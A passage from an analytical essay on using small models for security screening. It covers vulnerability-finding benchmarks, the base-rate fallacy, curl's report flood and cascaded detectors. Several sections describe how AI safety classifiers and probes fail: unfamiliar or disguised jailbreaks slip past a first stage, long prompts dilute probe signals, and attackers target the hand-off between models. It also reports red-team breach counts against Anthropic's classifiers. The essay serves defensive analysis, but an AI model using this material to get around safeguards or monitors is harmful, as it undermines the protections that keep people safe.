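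Cisco's figure of under two seconds per task is throughput, not latency. It comes from dividing 15 minutes by 500 tasks, but 16 tasks ran at a time and each took about 28 seconds. The model generated text for only two of those seconds. The rest was spent running its commands and managing the isolated environment, so an even smaller model would hardly be faster.

For flaw search, 28 seconds is quick enough to check every code change. Help Net Security's *Cisco’s open-weight Antares models make vulnerability localization cheaper* also notes that universities and small security teams can run the models on their own hardware without sending private code to anyone. At release, though, they could download only the two smaller models. Cisco kept the 3-billion-parameter model, which has the headline score, for internal use.

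### Large codebases and repaired code

Antares does best where a text search can cover most of the code. On the 20 codebases smaller than 100 kilobytes, Antares-1B scored 0.843 and Antares-3B 0.828, higher than any other model. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Antares on codebases over 10 megabytes, which make up almost half of the test. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, Antares-3B scores below 0.04.

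Vijay and colleagues attribute this to the number of false leads. A large program may contain hundreds of calls that look unsafe, nearly all of them harmless, and the model has to work out which one an attacker can reach. Flaws that span five or more files are also very hard for every model, because finding one of the files doesn't reveal the others. More searching alone does not solve this. GPT-5.5 improved slightly with 30 commands instead of 15, but did much worse with 100.

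The results are even worse on repaired code, where Antares-3B named supposedly flawed files in 97% of the codebases whose flaw the developers had already fixed. Its training may explain this. Every codebase it trained on contained a flaw, and the scoring rewarded submitting files and discouraged giving up early, so training did little to teach it when to report nothing. Some of the repaired codebases may contain other flaws of the same type, but that can't explain why GLM-5.2 reported nothing for 58% of them.

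This limits what Antares is good for. If an advisory says that a program has a certain flaw, Antares can cheaply suggest where to look. If nobody knows whether the program has a flaw, GLM-5.2 may be the better choice despite its lower F1 score, because its reports are stronger evidence that a flaw exists.

Better training might fix part of this. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a specialist security model that classifies single functions. It scored an F1 of 0.873, against 0.833 for the best general model. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless functions, while the general models flagged 15% to 46%. Its developers had deliberately made it cautious about flagging functions, which lowered its recall somewhat.

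However, telling a flaw from its repair is hard even for models trained on both. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) describes a language model that checks source code quickly and was trained on data that included repaired functions. The model ranked the flawed version above the repaired one in only 47.6% of pairs. A security fix often changes just a few lines and leaves the risky-looking code around them the same, so a model that has learned what dangerous code generally looks like will flag both versions.

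### The dispute over Mythos Preview's showcase flaws

A more public argument about small models began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic described a few of the flaws the model had found but withheld over 99% of them because nobody had fixed them yet. Outsiders could therefore test other models only on the flaws Anthropic had described, mainly one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, two free operating systems.

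The FreeBSD flaw is 17 years old and fairly simple. A function copies a credential from the network into a 128-byte space that has 96 bytes left, without checking whether it fits. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker can overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take control of the machine.

The OpenBSD flaw is 27 years old and much subtler. The code that handles network connections doesn't check one number against its lower limit. It also compares numbers in a way that gives the wrong answer when they are about two billion apart. An attacker who picks the right number can satisfy two contradictory conditions at once, which empties a list that the code then tries to extend.

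Fort gave eight models the FreeBSD function on its own and explained that the length came from a network packet. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Most of them also flagged the repaired function. Their most common mistake was to argue that a negative length could pass the new check, although the program stores the length as a type that can't be negative.

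Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem in the OpenBSD function, while Kimi K2 identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound behavior", which is central to this flaw.

Larger models were not always better. In another of Fort's tests, a short Java program appears to put a user's input into a database command but discards the input first. GPT-OSS-20b followed the steps correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-4.1 models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on both operating-system flaws, also got it wrong. None of the models was trained to specialize in security, and some weren't small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time.

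Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The full attack needs over 1,000 bytes, and only 304 fit. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack across 15 network requests, which none of the other models suggested. Some proposed shorter attacks that might work, but Fort didn't build or test them.

### Scanning the FreeBSD kernel for under $100

Critics objected that finding a flaw in a function someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. A week later, AISLE published its scan of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of that operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model.

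For each file, the model first writes a short briefing on where outside data comes in and which memory areas have a fixed size. In a second request, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, before a final request to accept or reject it. The model never runs the code or decides where to look next.

AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models, with three runs each, found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the repaired function every time in Fort's earlier test, never did so here, but it now missed the real flaw once. The extra reviews evidently removed many false reports, but also some real ones. Reports of other, nonexistent flaws in the same file didn't count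 against a model.

The full scan took ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic reviews. AISLE's staff, with help from AI coding assistants, examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD.

AISLE's article lists two bugs as confirmed but describes the maintainer confirming only one, in a piece of code that had never received a fix from 2017. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating a third, a memory error about 26 years old, when the article came out. The scan found real bugs that earlier reviews had missed, but nobody knows how many of the hundreds of other reports were real or how many flaws the scanner missed. AISLE concedes that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that the company's commercial system found.

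In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. With Gemma 4 31B, a model that fits on a consumer graphics card, 30 reports survived the reviews. Only one described a real defect, and it wasn't the showcase flaw. The model missed that flaw because it relied on a length check that the code doesn't contain. It found the flaw in all 17 further runs on that file, so the miss was bad luck.

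The false reports were a more lasting problem. clearbluejar added another request asking the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut the 30 reports to five and kept the showcase flaw in all five trials that included it.

### Semgrep's whole-file test

Semgrep, which sells its own code scanners, got much worse results with larger models. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models the whole file containing each showcase flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two were open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model had eight tries per file.

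A model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of what was wrong with it in only three of these 80 runs. GPT-5.4 did so twice for FreeBSD, and Qwen did so once for OpenBSD. None of the three explanations was complete.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. For FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in six. For OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 found all three elements of the flaw in one run and two in the other seven. Gemini failed all eight runs on OpenBSD, and DeepSeek once listed every element but concluded that the code was safe.

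Semgrep presents this as evidence against AISLE's first experiment. It shows how much easier the task becomes once somebody has isolated the function, but it isn't evidence that small models are worse than large ones, since the large models also failed on whole files. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview or any model as small as GPT-5.4-nano.

### How prompts and software could explain the difference

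Differences in scoring partly explain why GPT-5.4-nano found the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file when Claude Opus 4.6 apparently couldn't. Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of eight whole-file runs, but only after naming a different bug, so Semgrep didn't count these runs as successes. AISLE's scanner can report several flaws per file, and a correct report counts wherever it appears in the list.

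The prompts also differed. Semgrep only asked the model to find the vulnerability. AISLE's scanner first had the model list the fixed-size memory areas and the data arriving from outside, then showed it examples of common memory errors. These prompts nearly describe the answer when the flaw is that outside data gets copied into a fixed-size area. The method is still fair because the scanner used the same prompts on every file without knowing where the flaws were. But it should help much less with flaws that don't fit a familiar pattern, and AISLE reported no success at finding the OpenBSD flaw in a whole-file scan.

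A later and larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), gave ten inexpensive general models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's systems had previously found. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. On average, a single pass found only 68% of what a model found in four, so a cheap model's performance depends heavily on running it repeatedly. Mixing models also helped. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128.

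The cheap models did well on web applications but poorly on C, the language of most operating systems, where the median model found 31% of the flaws. When given a briefing, all ten models missed the same eleven flaws, nine of them in C. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE and disclose this conflict of interest, suggest that C flaws often depend on what happens across many separate functions, so the evidence lies outside the file. The study measured only recall, included no leading large model for comparison, and used only flaws that an AI system had already found.

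AISLE concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system. The system clearly matters, but so does the model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared 24 model configurations within the same system and found that the share of false security reports ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%.

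### What small models do well

Small models can recognise a common type of flaw in a short piece of code, and with the right training they can search a small codebase as well as a large model. They are also cheap enough to run several times on every file, which finds many of the flaws a single pass misses. They do badly when the evidence spans many files, when a flaw depends on several unusual conditions, or when they have to recognise that a few changed lines have made the code safe.

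Large models have their clearest lead in building working exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The review found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. Companies reported far more serious flaws after getting access to the model, but they had also started spending far more to find them. In the heavily checked code of the data-transfer tool curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

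Fort has since cited a University of California, Berkeley census of AI-discovered flaws, in which AISLE ranks above Anthropic in four of eight categories, including total published flaws. This shows that a company can find many flaws without Mythos Preview. But AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so the census doesn't show that small models found the flaws. The census also excludes flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet disclosed.

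Building exploits helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false reports than earlier models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of findings were still false when the security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos and two other large models on its products. The rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems.

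### Whether the result carries over to event screening

The lesson from Antares about training probably applies to other tasks. Practice on one narrow task made up for a 250-fold difference in size because a program could check the answers. Small specialists should therefore do well on spam and common malware, where checked examples are plentiful, but not necessarily on new kinds of attack.

These accuracy figures don't apply to the imaginary network, where only one event in ten million is hostile. Most of the tests used code that contained a flaw. A detector that raised false alarms as often as Antares-3B does on repaired code would flag about 970 million harmless events a day.

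The briefings and repeated reviews that make small models useful for finding flaws are also too slow for most events. An event screener usually has time for only one quick pass, and small models were least reliable under that condition.

Hostile events also differ from software flaws, such as a forgotten length check, because someone designs them and may try to evade detection. A scammer, for example, may rewrite a message until it gets past the filter. A specialist for screening events therefore needs its own comparison with a large model, on realistic traffic, at the same false positive rate, and with attackers trying to fool both.

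## False alarms and two-stage screening

The third premise is that a specialist's errors stay manageable when it checks everything. A detector that catches nearly every attack can still be useless if it flags too many harmless events. On a network where one event in ten million is hostile, most false-alarm rates that sound low are far too high.

### A million false alarms for 99 real ones

A specialist with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would do excellently in most published tests. On the imaginary billion-event network, it would catch 99 attacks a day and raise about a million false alarms, so anyone who opened an alarm at random would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding an attack. The general formula is:

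share of alarms that are real = (recall × hostile events) ÷ (recall × hostile events + false positive rate × harmless events)

The table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50% |
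| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 91% |

About one event in ten million is hostile, so the false positive rate must also be about one in ten million for half the alarms to be real. Recall has much less effect on the share of alarms that are real. At that false positive rate, cutting recall from 99% to 50% lowers the share from a half to a third, while a tenfold rise in false positives lowers it to 9%.

The base rate is the share of events that are hostile, and statisticians call ignoring it the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the classic statement of the problem for computer security, begins with a medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who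 test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

Axelsson imagined an office with a few dozen computers that together write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each affect ten of those records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% would be real. The base rate on the billion-event network is 200 times lower, so the false positive rate would also have to be 200 times lower to keep the same share of real alarms.

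Several of the detectors tested by then had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the office could tolerate. A few came close to the target, including the best one in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. But detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems.

Test scores can hide the problem because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. In the main test by Majhi and colleagues, 97.8% of the prompts flagged by the LightGBM jailbreak classifier they timed were attacks. However, 55% of all the test prompts were attacks. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.6%, so on the billion-event network the classifier would raise about 26 million false alarms while catching 96 attacks.

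Proving that a detector's false positive rate is low enough is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, a tester would have to run the detector on about 30 million harmless events without a false alarm. Majhi and colleagues' test on unfamiliar attacks contained 100 harmless prompts. An operator can get a better estimate by running the detector on live traffic for a day without acting on its alerts. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the share of events the detector flags is close to its false positive rate.

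Attackers with general models might raise the base rate by attacking more often. If the network received 100,000 hostile events a day instead of 100, half the alarms would be real at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. That would help a system that blocks events automatically, but not a team that has to read the alarms, because there would be about 200,000 a day.

### How many alarms people can review

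Suppose the company employs ten analysts, who each work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on each alarm. Together they can review 480 alarms a day. If they pick these at random from the million that the specialist raises, they will find an attack about once every three weeks.

The analysts would find just as many attacks if the specialist checked only one event in 2,000. It would then raise about 500 alarms a day, and they could read nearly all of them. Checking the other 99.95% of events adds nothing, so the company gains nothing from a cheaper model. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10, and reading every alarm from a full check would cost $10 million a day. The specialist's billion verdicts, at a millionth of a dollar each, would cost $1,000.

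Analysts can do better by sorting the alarms by score and reading the top 480. This is equivalent to raising the threshold until the false positive rate is about one in two million. How many attacks they catch then depends on the specialist's recall at that threshold, which few published tests report. If recall is 30%, the company pays to check everything but catches 30 of the day's 100 attacks.

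False alarms also tend to come in groups. One misconfigured printer might set off 50,000 of them, and an analyst who recognises the pattern can silence them all with one rule. A million false alarms may therefore take much less work than a million separate investigations, but each such rule also silences the alarms for any attack that matches the same pattern.

Reviewers also stop paying attention when too many alarms are false. Axelsson cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so Axelsson was reasoning by analogy. He guessed that an ordinary office would ignore a system with so many false alarms.

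Responding to flags automatically removes the need for reviewers, but false alarms then affect users directly. A company couldn't block a million harmless logins and messages a day, but it could perhaps ask for a second login code that often, since entering one takes each person only a few seconds. The number of false positives a defender can accept therefore depends on what happens after a flag, and it is highest for the mildest responses.

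### curl's bug bounty

The base rate is usually much higher in flaw search, because a large program may contain many real flaws. But someone still has to check each report, and small models can produce a lot of reports, as the tests on repaired code showed.

Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Stenberg, recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and other blog posts how they have dealt with floods of both bad and good reports. In 2019, curl began paying outsiders for finding security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. In the programme's earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, so the team read six or seven reports for each one. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, or more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability, as people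 submitted many plausible but false AI-written reports. Stenberg describes disproving them as a serious mental toll. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Then the reports improved. By April, Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem, although almost every report still showed signs of AI use. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, and many more of the other reports described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025.

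That left the team busier than ever. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. A real vulnerability takes more work than a false alarm, because once the team confirms it, they have to write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. In October they began handling minor vulnerabilities in public, hoping that others would help. Stenberg wrote that the project lacked the "bandwidth, manpower or even will" to continue at that pace, and conceded that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the published flaws.

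The next batch came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. The maintainers worked on them for days and confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. When he published the post, the team still hadn't fixed 11 of the bugs.

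Those 45 reports were mostly about trivial problems, but someone at Anthropic had used the same scanner in September to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of anyone uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A maintainer who ignored the scanner's reports to save time would have missed this one.

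curl's experience is evidence about review capacity, not about small models, since most reporters don't say which tools they used. It also shows that fewer false alarms don't always solve the problem. Reports that are 15% right are about 1,500 times more likely to be real than alarms on the billion-event network, and they still overwhelmed the people who had to act on them.

### Passing on only the suspicious items

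The usual answer to false alarms is a cascade. The small model's flags only decide which items the large model checks, so the operator can set its threshold low and tolerate many false positives. If the small model costs c1 per item, the large one costs c2, and the small model passes on a share f of all items, then:

cost per item = c1 + f × c2

Suppose the small model costs a millionth of a dollar per event, the large one costs one cent, and the small model passes on a fraction f = 0.1% of events. For a billion events a day, the small model costs $1,000 and the large model, which runs on a million of them, costs $10,000, for a total of $11,000. Running the large model on everything would cost $10 million. Most of the money goes to the large model, so in this example a cheaper small model would save very little, and passing on fewer events would save more.

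Dividing by c2 shows that the cascade costs c1/c2 + f times as much as running the large model on every item. A cascade that passes on 10% of items therefore costs at least a tenth as much as the large model alone, even if the small model is free.

The false positive rates of the two models multiply. If the small model passes on one harmless event in 1,000, the large model can wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 of those for the whole system to have a false positive rate of one in ten million. That is still demanding, particularly because the harmless events that reach the large model are the ones that look most like attacks, so its false positive rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic.

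Recall multiplies too:

recall of the cascade = share of attacks the small model passes on × share of those that the large model catches

In a cascade, the large model can correct the small model's false alarms but not its misses, because it checks only what the small model passes on. If the small model passes 95% of attacks to the large model, and the large model catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the small model passes on only 60%, the cascade can't catch more than 60%, however good the large model is.

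Some cascades also block an item without running the large model when the small model's score is very high. This saves money, but the large model can no longer correct false alarms among those items. The limit on recall stays the same, because an attack that the small model clears still gets through.

Sun, Chen and Li warn in *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) that attackers can also target the hand-over to the stronger model, either to keep a hostile input from reaching it or to send it needless work and raise the bill.

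### Attacks that never reach the large model

Majhi and colleagues measured how much a weak first stage can harm a cascade. Their cascade checks each prompt against a list of fixed text patterns, then LightGBM scores it from 0 to 1, based mainly on its words and phrases. Only prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 go on to Mamba, a 130-million-parameter language model. Both models are small, but Mamba is better at recognising unfamiliar attacks.

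The cascade was tested on 3,196 attacks from collections that neither model had trained on. The patterns and LightGBM together missed 2,307 of them, or 72%. Mamba then caught 397 of those, but the other 1,910 got through, nearly all because LightGBM had scored them too low to pass on to Mamba. Overall, the cascade caught about 40% of the attacks, whereas Mamba on its own caught 97.5%.

LightGBM's scores didn't show when an input was unfamiliar. The model had learned which words tend to appear in attacks, so it scored attacks without those words as harmless. A cascade that passes on only uncertain cases relies on the small model giving intermediate scores when it is wrong, but LightGBM often gave unfamiliar attacks scores near zero.

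Passing more prompts to the second stage improves the cascade's F1, which fell from 0.573 to 0.478 when the band of scores passed on was narrowed to 0.45 to 0.55. Mamba alone scored 0.981. These F1 scores need some care, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks and a detector that flagged everything would score 0.985. The cascade cost $3.58 per million prompts and Mamba alone cost $6.80, so in this case the operator would have saved about three dollars per million prompts but lost more than half of the recall.

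The cascade did much better on familiar attacks, with an F1 of 0.911, but LightGBM alone scored 0.968 on the same prompts. The fixed text patterns probably account for the difference, since they classified 18% of the prompts before LightGBM could process them. Adding a low-compute stage whose decisions can be final may therefore make a system worse even on the attacks it was built for.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

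A more successful cascade guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved it in three steps. The name comes from the "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

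The previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the prompt, so Anthropic replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as Claude writes it. This was safer but cost 50% more.

Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It costs about a third as much and passes on about 10% of exchanges. By the cost formula, the pair should cost 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of what the larger classifier would cost on all traffic, and the smaller one should account for 77% of the total, which matches the paper's figure. The new system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but a more efficient large classifier had already cut the cost threefold. The cascade contributed only about a factor of two, and it couldn't have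 saved much more because its first stage costs a third as much as its second.

The third step meant that the first stage needed almost no extra computation. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each token, and these differ measurably between harmful and harmless text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

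The probe scores an answer token by token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore made the tokens with the highest scores count most during training. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

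In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight, instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe. This works because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers do. The system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier.

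Anthropic paid people to attack each version. In the table, a serious breach is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cost is relative to the previous system.

| System | Computing cost | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
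| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate of breaches per attempt, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust. One breach is too few to support that ranking. If the system were as easy to break as the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would still produce one breach or none about half the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also differed somewhat between rounds. The results do support the claim that a 40-fold cut in cost caused no obvious loss of security.

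In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the system scored queries without blocking any. Anthropic's earlier published version flagged 0.38%. The new rate is low enough for a chatbot, where a false alarm means one user doesn't get an answer. On the billion-event network, it would produce 500,000 flags a day, about 5,000 times as many as a false positive rate of one in ten million would produce.

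Unlike other small models, the probe only works on text that a large model is already processing. Anthropic already runs Claude on every exchange, so producing the activations takes no extra computation. A company that wants to check packets, files or emails has no such model running and would have to pay to run one.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when it built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that a probe costs over 10,000 times less than asking a language model to judge each prompt. The table compares the error rates of DeepMind's chosen probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model.

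| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack conversations with several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised attack requests | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe matches the general model on plain requests and does better on harmless security questions, but it misses about twice as many of the attacks that are harder to recognise. In a cascade, the first stage most needs to pass those attacks on to the second.

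Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini. With 8% of prompts going to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide and overlap. They also report beating Gemini Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that would mean sending on only about 2% of prompts, so this result probably refers to a different setting.

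Very long prompts were the hardest to classify. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in prompts of up to a million tokens, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Some designs that used the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught all of these attacks but also flagged 44% to 82% of harmless long prompts. This is the base-rate problem within a single document, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which cut misses to 3% and false positives to 1.2%.

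The work led Google to use probes in its public Gemini products. The researchers caution that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

The same principle can work within a single probe. The probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple weighted sum of activations and adds more complicated terms, such as products of several activations, only when the verdict is unclear. This performed about as well as always using every term and took little more computation than the simple sum.

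### Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft divides the work of finding flaws in a similar way. Its MDASH system uses more than 100 AI agents to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the company added MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a compact model built for security work. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports that the model can handle up to 90% of the tasks, leaving the hardest 10% to OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4.

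Together the two models scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding real vulnerabilities in large codebases, about 12 percentage points more than Claude Mythos. Suleyman and Gallot, Microsoft executives announcing a product, put the saving at 50%. That figure is relative to MDASH's previous combination of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, not to one large model doing everything.

If the specialist were free and all tasks were the same size, sending 10% of them to GPT-5.4 would cost a tenth as much as sending all of them. The actual saving is smaller, partly because the old system already used a cheaper model for some of the work. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, so the 10% sent to GPT-5.4 may well account for much more than 10% of the cost.

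The announcement gives no score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash without GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how much of the 96% the specialist could reach alone. It also doesn't explain how MDASH determines which tasks are hard. If the specialist misses a flaw in code that seems easy, GPT-5.4 may never examine it.

### A different job for the small model

The best results in this section come from combining models. Google's probe and Gemini did better together than separately, Anthropic's probe works with a language model, and Microsoft kept GPT-5.4 for the hardest tasks. The larger model doesn't have to be very large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small general model. But it has to be noticeably better than the first stage at the cases that are hard for the first stage.

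This weakens the case for using small models alone. At a base rate of one in ten million, if a person must review every flag, a specialist working alone would have to be more accurate than any detector described here. A specialist can work alone where the response to a flag is mild and automatic, or where attacks are common enough that most flags are right, as with spam. It has to work alone where there is no time for a second check, such as on a switch that must forward each packet within a microsecond.

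A cascade removes the second premise's requirement that the small model be nearly as good as a large general model. The small model can raise thousands of false alarms for every real one, as long as it rarely labels an attack harmless. Developers should therefore train and test it for recall when it flags no more than the share of items the large model can check, rather than for overall accuracy. High recall is hardest to achieve on new kinds of attack, where LightGBM failed. A second stage that misses the same kinds of attack as the first would not catch them even if it received them.

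A cascade also makes the defender dependent on a large model again, though only for a small part of the traffic. In the worked example, the large model checks one event in 1,000 but accounts for ten elevenths of the cost. Small models make it affordable to check everything once, but the defender still has to pay for a good second check and for people to handle what it finds.

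## When wide coverage beats an attacker's probing

A defender who can afford to check everything and can handle the false alarms still needs the checks to leave an attacker too few openings to succeed. Whether this fourth premise holds depends mainly on how close the defender can get to finding every opening, and on whether the attacker needs many openings or only one.

### A hundred flaws and two searchers

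In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled a race to find software flaws. A program contains N flaws. An attacker spends effort A on searching and a defender spends effort D, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it finds that the defender has missed.

The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N, which mathematicians write as min(N, A). The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest, a share (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N of the total. If the two searches are independent, the defender will on average have missed the same share of the attacker's finds. Multiplying gives the expected number of flaws that the attacker can use:

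E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Unpatched flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender both search more, the attacker benefits until each side has found half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this effect "gap exploitation". But the number of flaws is finite, so a defender who keeps searching eventually misses few, which they call "defensive saturation". They compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is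 worth far more than twice as much as one along half of it, because an invader can walk around half a wall.

When the defender finds nearly every flaw, the attacker's strength hardly matters. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the attacker puts in ten times as much effort as the defender. If the defender finds 10, this attacker finds all 100 and can use the 90 that the defender missed, whereas an equally matched attacker could use only nine. If the defender finds 90, the stronger attacker can use 10 and the equally matched one can still use nine. Near-complete coverage is therefore the best case for the fourth premise.

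The average is misleading, though, if the attacker needs only one flaw. When both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has 0.99 usable flaws on average, which is a 99% chance of having found the one the defender missed. An attacker who finds only 10 flaws has a 10% chance against the same defender.

### What saturation requires

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders later. The pattern can also occur without these conditions.

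- Local defence superiority: an attack on a fully covered point almost always fails.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender fully covers every point.
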